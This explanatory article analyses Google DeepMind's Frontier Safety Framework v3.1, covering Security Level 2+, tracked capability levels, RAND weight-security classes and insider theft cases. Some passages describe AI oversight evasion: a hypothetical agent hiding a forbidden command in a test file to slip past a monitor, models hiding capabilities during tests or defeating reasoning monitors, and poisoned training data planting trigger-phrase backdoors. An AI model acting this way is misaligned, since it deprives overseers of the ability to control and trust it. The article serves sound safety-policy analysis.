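# Google's Security Level 2+ and tracked capability levels for Gemini models

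## What did Google change, and when?

The Frontier Safety Framework governs how Google tests and secures its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and decides whether to release them. It applies chiefly to Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. On 17 April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of the framework (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), which made two main changes. Google raised the security it recommends from level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with certain weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It also added a lower tier of warning thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons and for a model's ability to evade human oversight.

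A security level describes how well a developer protects a model against theft, while a capability level describes what the model can do. Google recommends security level 2+ for a model that reaches any of three Critical Capability Levels (critical levels), one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A critical level is the threshold at which a model without safeguards may raise the risk of severe harm. The two tracked capability levels, for CBRN and for what Google calls stealth and situational awareness, are lower and concern significant rather than severe harm. Neither comes with a numbered security level, so the level 2+ recommendation does not apply to a model that has reached only a tracked level. Google decides for itself whether the security around such a model is adequate.

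The new edition came out on 17 April 2026, but people sometimes date both changes to September, because that is when the trade press picked them up. PPC Land, a news site for the online advertising business, covered the edition on 23 September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The article gives the April date in its first sentence and adds that Google had listed no newer edition since. But its headline is about level 2+ and the line beneath it is about the tracked tiers, so a hurried reader could easily take them for one September announcement.

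Google did little to publicise the change. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research institute GovAI, points out that this is the only edition Google released without a press release. Google instead added a short note to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), its blog post about the previous edition. The post still carries its original date of 22 September 2025. The note covers the tracked levels and the fuller account of the risk process, but doesn't mention level 2+.

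Version 3.1 was still the current edition in early December 2026 and heads the list of editions on Google DeepMind's website. The company calls the April 2026 text its latest framework in the model card (a short public data sheet) for the recently released *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still sorts its findings by critical and tracked levels.

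### Models, weights and safety frameworks

In the AI industry, a "frontier model" is a system at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Google DeepMind defines it as a general-purpose model, trained on a large body of data, that comes close to or exceeds other Google models in its ability to reason and to act on its own. The company counts several versions of a model as one if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

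A model like Gemini consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model responds usefully, and they then hold everything it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

When people use Gemini through an app, the weights stay on Google's machines. To prevent harm, Google can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen prompts and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. Stealing a copy of the weights, known as exfiltration, lets a thief run the model on their own hardware, where Google cannot screen or monitor its use or cut off access. Google also cannot recall the copy. The refusal training remains, because it is part of the weights, but the thief can train the model further until it no longer refuses. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*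 (2025) says that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards."

Google's framework has two kinds of protection. Security mitigations protect model weights from copying and tampering. Deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and monitoring, limit what people can do with a model that Google itself runs. Level 2+ covers only security mitigations. Google based its scale on a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 according to the strongest attacker it should stop. Google added Level 2+, which combines RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

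Most large AI developers now have a document like Google's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these documents as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced AI at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. The first company piloted such a policy that September, and METR later counted twelve developers with one. According to METR, the policies typically include thresholds at which a model's abilities would call for new protection, rules for securing the model's weights, and safeguards for released models. Developers write the policies in advance so that they decide what to test for, and what a bad result would require, before they have a finished model they want to sell.

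### The four editions

Google published version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, making it the third frontier developer with a safety framework by the GovAI reviewer's count. This version set critical levels in four areas: autonomy (a model that could, for example, rent hardware and run copies of itself), biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning the work of making AI systems more capable. Google also defined five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, but did not yet specify which security level each threshold required. These numbers do not match those in later editions. Google's level 2 in 2024 corresponded roughly to levels 3 to 4 on the RAND scale of the time, so it is not the same standard as the "level 2" of 2025.

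In Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, Google replaced its own scale with RAND's and recommended a security level for each misuse threshold. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an archive copy from AGORA, lists SL2 for CBRN and for both cyber thresholds that existed then, and SL3 and SL4 for the two ML R&D thresholds. There was no threshold for manipulation. Version 2.0 also contained Google's first section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

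With version 3.0, on 22 September 2025, Google added the critical level for harmful manipulation, which it labelled exploratory. It also moved ML R&D out of the misuse category into a separate section and extended its pre-release safety review for that area to large-scale internal use. The security recommendations for the misuse thresholds changed little. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security level 2 for CBRN, cyber (by now a single threshold) and the new manipulation threshold. Version 3.1 came less than seven months later. The table compares the recommendations.

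| Risk | Security level, version 2.0 | Security level, version 3.0 | Security level, version 3.1 | Tracked level in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2 | 2 | 2+ | Yes, without a security level |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 2+ | None |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | 2 | 2+ | None |
| ML R&D | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | Stealth and situational awareness (combined with misalignment), without a security level |

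CBRN is the only row in which both changes appear. Google kept the wording of the three misuse thresholds from version 3.0, so a model has to be just as capable as before to cross one of them. Google now thinks a model that does so should have stronger protection.

Google DeepMind recommends each security level as the minimum for the whole field of frontier AI, and says its own protection may often exceed it. The move from 2 to 2+ is therefore a change in a published standard, and we can't tell from it whether Google's own defences changed between 16 and 18 April.

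### The six changes in the change log

At the end of version 3.1 Google lists what is new since version 3.0. There are six entries:

1. Tracked levels for CBRN, with a process for reducing the risk and deciding whether to accept what remains.
2. A single domain for ML R&D and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), in place of the earlier exploratory section on misalignment, with a similar process for its tracked level.
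3. Security Level 2+ for the CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation critical levels, to protect against insiders and attackers who are not states.
4. More detail on the risk management process.
5. A description of Google's internal governance.
6. A glossary.

Rijo treats the first three as substantive and the other three as editorial. That is broadly right, although some of it has to be inferred from the entries.

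The first entry refers to CBRN tracked levels in the plural, but, as Rijo also noticed, Google defines only one. The second entry is the hardest to decode because it doesn't name the level it adds, which covers stealth and situational awareness. Google had used almost the same definition, word for word, since version 2.0 under the name "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1". It describes a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. In version 3.0, Google called its misalignment thresholds illustrative and gave no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the stealth level must undergo periodic assessments of the risk that remains after safeguards, and Google must find that risk acceptable before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk use internally.

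The merger also dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which in the older editions covered a model that could undermine control even while its developers monitored its written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, and the change log does not list the removal.

The third entry, which contains the entire Level 2+ change, is clearly substantive, and the sixth, the glossary, is clearly editorial. The fifth adds a one-paragraph governance section saying that Google has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. I would call it editorial too if it weren't written in the first person.

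Google named the councils that reviewed its response plans in version 2.0, but it names no one in the new section, which the GovAI reviewer calls thin.

The change in the fourth entry is more than "editorial". Much of the added detail only spells out existing practice in five steps, but Google also rewrote the rule on when it must reassess an updated model. Under version 1.0, it aimed to test whenever effective compute (a combined measure of model size, data, algorithms and computing power) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3.0, a new version of a model needed a further assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now it needs one only if Google DeepMind also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. On paper, this trigger is narrower and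 leaves more to Google's judgement.

At least two further differences between the texts do not appear in the log. For ML R&D, version 3.0 required a safety review before "large scale" internal deployments, and version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to build Google's own security infrastructure or to automate AI research. The requirement now depends on a deployment's risk rather than its size. Google also committed in 2025 to update the framework at least once a year, but it now commits to review it that often, and a review can leave the text unchanged.

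## How does a tracked level differ from a critical level?

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. A tracked level is lower and covers harm that Google calls "significant but not severe." Both kinds of level describe the model without its safeguards. Even if Google trains a model to refuse every question about nerve agents, the model can still reach the CBRN levels, because they are based on the help it could give without those refusals.

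Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind treated a model below every critical level as acceptable by default, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Version 3.1 added tracked levels and limited that default to models below every critical level and every tracked level. Google must now make a decision about a model that reaches a tracked level but no critical level.

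Google has given only a short reason for adding tracked levels. In the April note on their blog post, Flynn and colleagues write that the new levels will help Google "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner." An earlier change may explain why Google needed them. In the September 2025 part of the post, Flynn and colleagues say they had sharpened the critical levels to pick out the threats that deserve the most rigorous handling, and narrower critical levels leave more of the less severe risks below them.

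### Alert thresholds

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are easy to confuse with tracked levels because both lie below a critical level. Google DeepMind places an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than a critical level to give advance warning. A model that crosses the threshold may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, perhaps before the next full assessment.

A tracked level is a threshold in its own right because a model that reaches it may already raise the risk of significant harm, even if no later version comes near the critical level. In a footnote to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI reviewer likewise calls tracked levels "substantive capability thresholds", whereas alert thresholds are early warning indicators.

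Google can adjust an alert threshold to keep an adequate safety buffer if models improve faster than expected. It can also update the threshold if a model crosses it but turns out to be far from the critical level, and the model's risks remain acceptable. Changing a tracked or critical level, however, means changing the published framework that defines it.

The framework contains no figures for the alert thresholds. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind tied them to its "early warning evaluations," the tests it uses to measure dangerous abilities, though for ML R&D it could also use evidence about its own research progress. In version 3.1, an alert threshold for any critical level may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. An outsider who knew a model's test scores couldn't be sure whether the model had crossed an alert threshold.

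Tracked levels have no alert thresholds of their own. Google DeepMind has not committed to a mark that would show a model was about to reach a tracked level. It does use early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to one, and it may run lighter versions of those tests on updated models.

### The seven thresholds

Rijo counts five critical levels and two tracked levels in version 3.1. The table puts each definition into plainer words.

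| Threshold | Type | What the model can do without safeguards | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Critical | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm with CBRN weapons | Severe |
| CBRN uplift | Tracked | Help the same people enough to create a material risk of CBRN attacks | Significant |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Critical | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm | Severe |
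| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Severe |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understand its surroundings and avoid basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Significant |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Critical | Speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates, as shown by its actual use | Severe |
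| ML R&D automation level 1 | Critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Severe |

"Uplift" in the weapons and cyber rows means extra help. Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI, where an attacker would still have resources such as textbooks and search engines. A new model can therefore reach a level even if a rival's model already offers the same help, although Google may consider the rival's model when deciding whether to release its own.

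The two CBRN levels concern only people with low to medium resources, the group that Google expects to gain most from a model's help. The cyber level covers additional harm by any attacker, whether a lone criminal or a government.

To reach the manipulation level, a model must be able to systematically and substantially change what people believe and do over the course of their interactions with it, in "identified high stakes contexts." Google doesn't list these contexts in the framework. It labels the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, and it warns that the definition may change substantially.

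The acceleration level is unusual because a model reaches it only after people have used the model to develop AI and progress has sped up substantially as a result. A laboratory test alone cannot establish that, so Google may also look at the pace of its own research. It considers this a fair guide because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does. The alert threshold is especially important for this level because the speed-up is already under way by the time a model meets the definition.

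The automation level depends on what a model could do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Cost is part of the definition, so a model that could replace a research team only at ten times the team's cost would not qualify. The phrase "any team" most naturally means that the model could replace whichever team one chose, but it could also mean that replacing a single team is enough, which a model would probably be able to do much sooner.

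Google is concerned that models at either ML R&D level could reduce society's ability to manage the risks of AI in general, and it doesn't tie either level to a particular attack. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind explained that a model with these abilities might also be better at undermining human control, and that developers would be tempted to deploy it more widely. Outsiders who obtained the model could use it to build other powerful systems.

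### Significant and severe harm

CBRN is the only risk for which Google DeepMind has defined a tracked level and a critical level in nearly the same words. The two definitions are below.

| Part of the definition | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Low to medium resourced actors | The same |
| Where Google looks for it | "Reference scenarios" | The same |
| What the help leads to | "additional expected harm" | "material risk of CBRN attacks" |
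| How bad the harm is | "at severe scale" | "significant but not severe" |

The main difference is in the last row, and Google doesn't explain it. The framework's glossary entries for the two kinds of level only repeat the words "severe" and "significant but not severe," and the glossary has no entry for "severe" or "significant." The framework gives no number of deaths or amount of damage to mark the boundary, and no example of an attack on either side of it. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI reviewer makes the same complaint and asks Google to say what separates the two in practice.

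The reviewer treats this as the only difference between the definitions, but the third row matters too. "Expected harm" normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For one scenario, the additional expected harm from a model would be:

(probability of an attack with the model − probability without it) × harm if the attack happens

Suppose a model adds one percentage point to the probability of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which amounts to 100 additional expected deaths. The critical level's definition doesn't make clear whether "severe scale" refers to the 10,000 deaths or the 100. The tracked level avoids this problem because it has separate criteria for whether the risk of an attack is material and how much harm an attack could do. However, its definition doesn't explain what counts as "material".

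Models on the severe side of the boundary need a safety case, which is a structured argument that their risk is acceptable, and have a recommended security level. Neither applies to models on the significant side.

Google has some justification for not giving an exact casualty figure, which would suggest more precision than anyone has. Google DeepMind says in its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, that it built its CBRN scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

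Still, Google says in the same passage that the estimates show roughly how large the harm could be and help it prioritise scenarios. If they are good enough for that, Google could probably publish a rough range for "severe," or describe one general example of each kind of harm, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Google's later wording has made the terms harder to follow. A passage from its October 2026 safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes the critical level for cyber as a potential for "significant uplift." It also groups two critical levels and one tracked level as "significant capability thresholds," so "significant" doesn't always refer to a tracked level. thezvi calls the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing."

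### An example with three versions of a model

Suppose Google scored a model's help with CBRN weapons from 0 to 100, with the tracked level at 40, the alert threshold at 70 and the critical level at 80. Google publishes no such scale, and it relies on expert judgement as well as test scores. A single score would also simplify the comparison, because the tracked and critical levels concern different amounts of harm.

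| Version of Model X | Score | New mark passed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Tracked level | The model could already contribute to significant harm |
| 2 | 72 | Alert threshold | The model or a successor may soon reach the critical level |
| 3 | 85 | Critical level | The model could contribute to severe harm |

Version 1 has passed a threshold, although it is far from the critical level. Google has to consider the risk the model poses now, even if it never builds a version 2.

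Version 2 has not reached the critical level, but Google must closely examine how near it is. Suppose Google's experts find that the score overstates what the model can do, that the critical level is still distant and that the risk remains acceptable. Google could then raise the alert threshold to 76. Version 2 would no longer be over that threshold, but it would still be above the tracked level, which stays at 40.

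Version 3 reaches the critical level even if it refuses every dangerous request in Google's app. Google may decide that good safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, but they don't bring the score back below 80.

A model would normally pass the tracked level before the critical level, because Google DeepMind puts alert thresholds only slightly below critical levels. This order is an assumption, however, and the framework has no rule fixing the distance between the two levels.

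### Risks without a tracked level

Google has not defined a tracked level for cyber or harmful manipulation, so the first threshold a model can reach in those areas is the alert threshold. If Model X were improving at cyberattacks instead, version 1 would not reach any threshold. The contents pages of Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon list separate assessments against tracked levels for CBRN and loss of control, but only critical-level assessments for cyber and manipulation.

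Google DeepMind says it "may include" tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops, but it gives no date and doesn't name the risks. It also doesn't explain why it started with CBRN. The GovAI reviewer argues that Google could better justify its choice of levels.

Google may be waiting to set a tracked level for manipulation because it still calls the critical level in that domain exploratory, and a lower threshold would be hard to set while the upper one is unsettled. The lack of a tracked level for cyber is harder to explain. Many cyberattacks do serious damage without coming near a catastrophe, and a model that made them easier could cause the kind of lesser harm that tracked levels are for.

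Under the framework, a model that falls just short of the cyber critical level, and reaches no other level, counts as acceptable. That doesn't mean Google would release it without safeguards. Google applies some protections throughout a model's development, and other company policies cover harms outside the framework.

### The stealth and situational awareness level

The second tracked level concerns what a model might do without a human attacker. Google DeepMind defines it by situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

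An AI agent that maintains a company's software might notice from the system's logs that a monitoring program checks the commands it runs directly, but that commands inside test files go unchecked. Noticing this would show situational awareness. If the agent could then hide a forbidden command in a test file without setting off the monitor, it would also have stealth. An agent with only one of these abilities would be less worrying, because it either couldn't get past the monitor or wouldn't know about it.

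The level measures ability, so a model can reach it without ever having misbehaved. Google may separately consider whether the model is inclined to use that ability when it assesses the remaining risk.

#### From instrumental reasoning to stealth

The stealth level is the successor to Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would achieve a goal, and it becomes a concern when one of those steps is avoiding human control. Flynn and colleagues described the old levels as warnings for when a model "starts to think deceptively."

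Google kept the threshold's wording almost unchanged but moved it to a lower category of harm. In 2025 it was an illustrative entry among the critical levels, which cover severe harm. It is now part of the working rules, in the category for significant harm.

Google DeepMind explains the stealth level's lower rank by describing it as the first stage of increasing misalignment risk. These risks "may begin to arise" at the stealth level and may become severe at the two ML R&D levels. The reasoning seems to be that a model able to evade oversight becomes far more dangerous once it can also do much of the work of building new AI systems.

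Under the older system, by contrast, Google DeepMind had suggested automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a safeguard for Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Such monitoring would no longer be enough at Level 2, which Google has since discarded. Google offered no safeguard for that level and wrote that research was under way.

With that step gone, a model could become much better at hiding its reasoning without crossing another threshold, unless it also became much better at AI research. According to thezvi's reading of the October report, Gemini 4 Argon can already often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers. Google's periodic assessments of models at the stealth level could pick up the problem, since they may take Google's own defences into account, but the framework no longer has a named level at which Google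 must treat it as a new stage of risk.

#### The problem of ruling danger out

The GovAI reviewer calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer also thinks this is arguably the most important tracked level to get right. Some of the vagueness comes from the phrase "basic oversight mechanisms," since Google doesn't say which mechanisms are basic. Most of it comes from "cannot rule out," which leaves open how much evidence is needed to rule something out.

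A strict reading of the phrase would cover almost any capable model, because nobody can prove that a complex system will never get around its overseers. The level would then do little to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. On a looser reading, Google can decide how much evidence is enough, and two careful teams could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached the level.

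There is still a good case for the "cannot rule out" wording, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the test required proof of danger, Google could treat a model as safe until someone caught it evading oversight. That would be a poor rule for this ability, because a model that is good at avoiding oversight may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for most other skills. Under the "cannot rule out" wording, a model is treated as having reached the level when the evidence is unclear. A false alarm should also have modest consequences, since Google intends its response to a tracked level to be proportionate to the lower risk.

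Google therefore puts the burden of proof in the right place, but has not said how to meet it. It could keep the phrase and specify which tests a model must fail, how hard testers must try to draw out its abilities, and how confident Google must be before ruling out the danger.

Google now uses similar language for other thresholds. In the October passage quoted by thezvi, Google says it "cannot rule out" that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the cyber and CBRN critical levels. There the phrase describes Google's confidence in its assessment and is not part of either level's definition. For the stealth level, the phrase is part of both the assessment and the definition. Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching a point at which Google could not rule out a serious loss of control. The framework sets no standard of evidence for either judgment.

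## What does Security Level 2+ add?

Google's scale is based on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and gives each class a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3. The table summarises the definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints them in full.

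| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
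| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC3, insiders | Far fewer resources and less expertise | Not specified | Access to sensitive company resources | Disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
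| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The budget rises a hundredfold between OC2 and the outside attackers in OC3. Google's level 2+ sits somewhere in that gap.

To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. Experts helped score each method's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance (a score above 1) of using the method it blocks, then adjusted the lists after further consultation. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the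 SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

SL2 mostly means doing ordinary company security thoroughly. Model weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff log in with hardware keys, and the company logs sensitive actions and tracks every copy of the weights. This should stop a lone professional attacker, or a skilled group looking for easy targets. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Google recommended SL2 for its CBRN and cyber thresholds from February 2025 until April 2026, so during that period its published standard for those thresholds did not aim to stop a dishonest employee.

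At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker has access or knowledge the company didn't expect, perhaps because the attacker works there. RAND mainly recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and limiting what each person can do. Authorised staff work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also keeps two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

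RAND has not added its own level 2+. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and applied them to research know-how as well as weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for much stronger protection, in which models run in heavily isolated facilities, and argues that developers could start building it with proven technology.

Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources, which affects the lower levels too. RAND's feasibility scores describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024. If a lone hacker with $10,000 and a capable AI model can now do what once took a team, a company could keep every SL2 defence in place and still be less secure than RAND intended.

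### The six additional measures

Google DeepMind gives six examples of what level 2+ may add to SL2. It doesn't explain them, but most are established practices in computer security.

**Insider risk teams** look for signs that an employee is stealing or preparing to steal. A single sign often has an innocent explanation, because people download large files for work and some have a second job. The teams can combine information that would otherwise stay with separate departments, such as network logs, building access records and declarations of outside work.

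Google would run background and identity checks on staff with sensitive access. These checks can expose a false identity or a relevant criminal record, and they make it harder for a rival to get its own candidate hired. They are much less useful against someone who joins honestly and changes their mind later.

**Review of training data.** An attacker can harm a model without stealing it. An attacker who slips altered examples into the training data might teach the model to behave normally until it sees a secret phrase, and then to ignore its safeguards. Developers often collect training data from public sources, so the attacker may not have to break in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe how poisoned data could lead a model to gather company secrets and leak them when triggered.

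Security Level 2+ adds **sandboxes for untrusted inputs**. A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from the rest of a company's systems. Untrusted inputs could include a file that a user uploads or a web page that a model reads. Such an input might exploit a flaw in the software that opens it, or cause the model to run harmful code. Inside a well-built sandbox, that code can't reach the model's weights.

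**Advanced red-teaming.** In red-teaming, a company has skilled people attack its own systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Google wants these teams to imitate well-resourced opponents, including "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, which break into a network and stay hidden for a long time. RAND uses the term mainly for state actors, so Google may test its defences against the methods of states, although it designed the extra measures in level 2+ for non-state attackers.

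Security Level 2+ adds threat hunting and round-the-clock response. Threat hunters assume that an intruder may already be inside and search for traces without waiting for an alarm. This is useful because, according to RAND, most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. Response must be available at all hours because a thief could finish copying the weights over a weekend.

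### Between SL2 and SL3

Google's examples draw on several parts of RAND's scale. RAND illustrates each level with a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures. The table compares Google's examples with the closest entries in the summaries of these benchmarks.

| Google's example for level 2+ | Closest RAND entry | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk team | Insider threat programme | SL3 |
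| Background and identity checks | No separate entry | None |
| Review of training data | None, because data poisoning is outside the report's scope | None |
| Sandboxes for untrusted inputs | Strict control of which applications may run, especially in sandboxes | SL4 |
| Advanced red-teaming | Advanced red-teaming by an elite outside team | SL3 |
| Threat hunting | Frequent checks for signs of a break-in | SL3 |
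| Round-the-clock response | Constant availability of qualified staff | SL2 |

Judging by the last row, round-the-clock response adds little, since a company following RAND's SL2 benchmark would already have qualified staff available at all times. The training data review does go beyond anything in RAND's 2024 scale. RAND wrote about theft, while Google's security measures are also meant to prevent unauthorised changes to a model.

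Level 2+ is very close to SL3 in the attackers it is meant to address. Google wants it to address insiders and well-resourced outsiders who are not states, the two groups that make up OC3. RAND defines SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" these attackers, but Google says only that the extra measures are "designed to address risks" from them. This is a weaker promise, because a company could considerably reduce the risk from a criminal syndicate and still lose its weights to one.

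Google also keeps some of the strongest protections for its own level 3. In a footnote, Google DeepMind says that level 3 may add three kinds of measure to those of level 2+:

- Measures against unilateral access, so that no employee can reach the weights alone. A second person might have to approve each request.
- Harder infrastructure, which usually means removing software and connections that an attacker could exploit.
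- Measures to stop data from leaving, such as blocking large transfers out of the network.

Level 4 may go further by isolating the weights and strengthening the security of data centres.

This division matters most for theft by insiders. Under level 2+, Google might check an engineer's background, watch for suspicious behaviour and respond at any hour. But if the engineer has a legitimate reason to use the weights and arouses no suspicion, the listed measures might not stop them from copying the weights single-handedly. Google would then depend on noticing the theft before the copy left its systems. RAND treats limits on access and interfaces that resist copying as critical defences against insiders, because they work even when nobody suspects the thief.

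I think an intermediate level is still reasonable. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND warns that costs rise steeply from level to level, and generally advises companies to put one level's controls firmly in place before investing in the next. An insider risk team and better red-teaming are useful steps that don't require a company to reorganise how its researchers work, but Google should not present them as a substitute for controls on what one person can do.

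### What the definition leaves open

None of the six measures is compulsory. Google writes that the additional measures "may include, for example" those on the list, and that it expects the concrete measures at every level to change substantially. A developer could adopt four of the six, or replace them all, and still say that it meets level 2+. Google has good reasons to keep some flexibility, since attackers change their methods and a detailed public list of defences could help them.

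Google applies the same approach to the rest of the scale. In another footnote, it says it adopts RAND's security goals and principles, but not the concrete measures in the benchmarks. It cites RAND's caution in support: the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform security teams' decisions without replacing them.

The quotation is fair but leaves out part of RAND's position. RAND wrote the benchmarks because companies with no common reference can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. It also warns that an organisation can follow every instruction in an overly flexible framework and still be insecure. A security team may have good reasons to depart from a benchmark, but if it falls short on many of them, it probably hasn't reached the level. Google adopts only the goals, so it gives up this way of checking whether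 it has reached a level.

RAND describes the attackers that levels 2, 3 and 4 are meant to withstand, but it has no level 2+. The goal of level 2+ therefore depends entirely on Google's wording, and Google doesn't define "well-resourced," which could describe a gang with $50,000 or a syndicate with $1 million. Google could fix this without revealing anything about its defences by stating the largest team and budget that level 2+ should withstand.

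In a later report, RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors and identified four foundations that a binding standard would need: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. Google's definition of level 2+ loosely covers the security requirements and omits the other three.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

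The insider measures in level 2+ are for theft and tampering, such as an employee copying the weights and selling them. An employee could also misuse the model without taking the weights, for example by using it on Google's own systems to plan a cyberattack. For misuse in the CBRN, cyber and manipulation domains, Google DeepMind considers its "baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient. It requires nothing further for now but continues to monitor the risk.

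Treating theft as a more serious problem than misuse by employees makes some sense. If an employee misuses a model on company machines, Google can keep records of the activity and cut off access, but it permanently loses that control once a copy is outside. Far fewer people are also able to misuse a model from inside Google than through a public app.

However, an employee with access to a version of Gemini without the public safeguards could get more dangerous help than any outside user. Google gives no evidence for its conclusion that the existing controls are enough.

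Background checks also appear in both the baseline controls and the examples of what level 2+ adds. If Google already checks everyone who can use its most capable models, that part of level 2+ may change little in practice. Perhaps Google means deeper checks for people who can access the weights, but the framework doesn't explain the difference.

### What the known insider cases involved

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI review, calls the stronger insider protection especially valuable because the field increasingly recognises insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. RAND's experts had reached a similar view by 2024. Two recent criminal cases, at Google and OpenAI, support this concern, but neither is known to involve stolen model weights.

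#### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google software engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*), Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a special network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

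Prosecutors did not mention model weights when they described the trade secrets. Ding took information about the systems that train and run large models, which could help a company build its own but would not give it a copy of Gemini.

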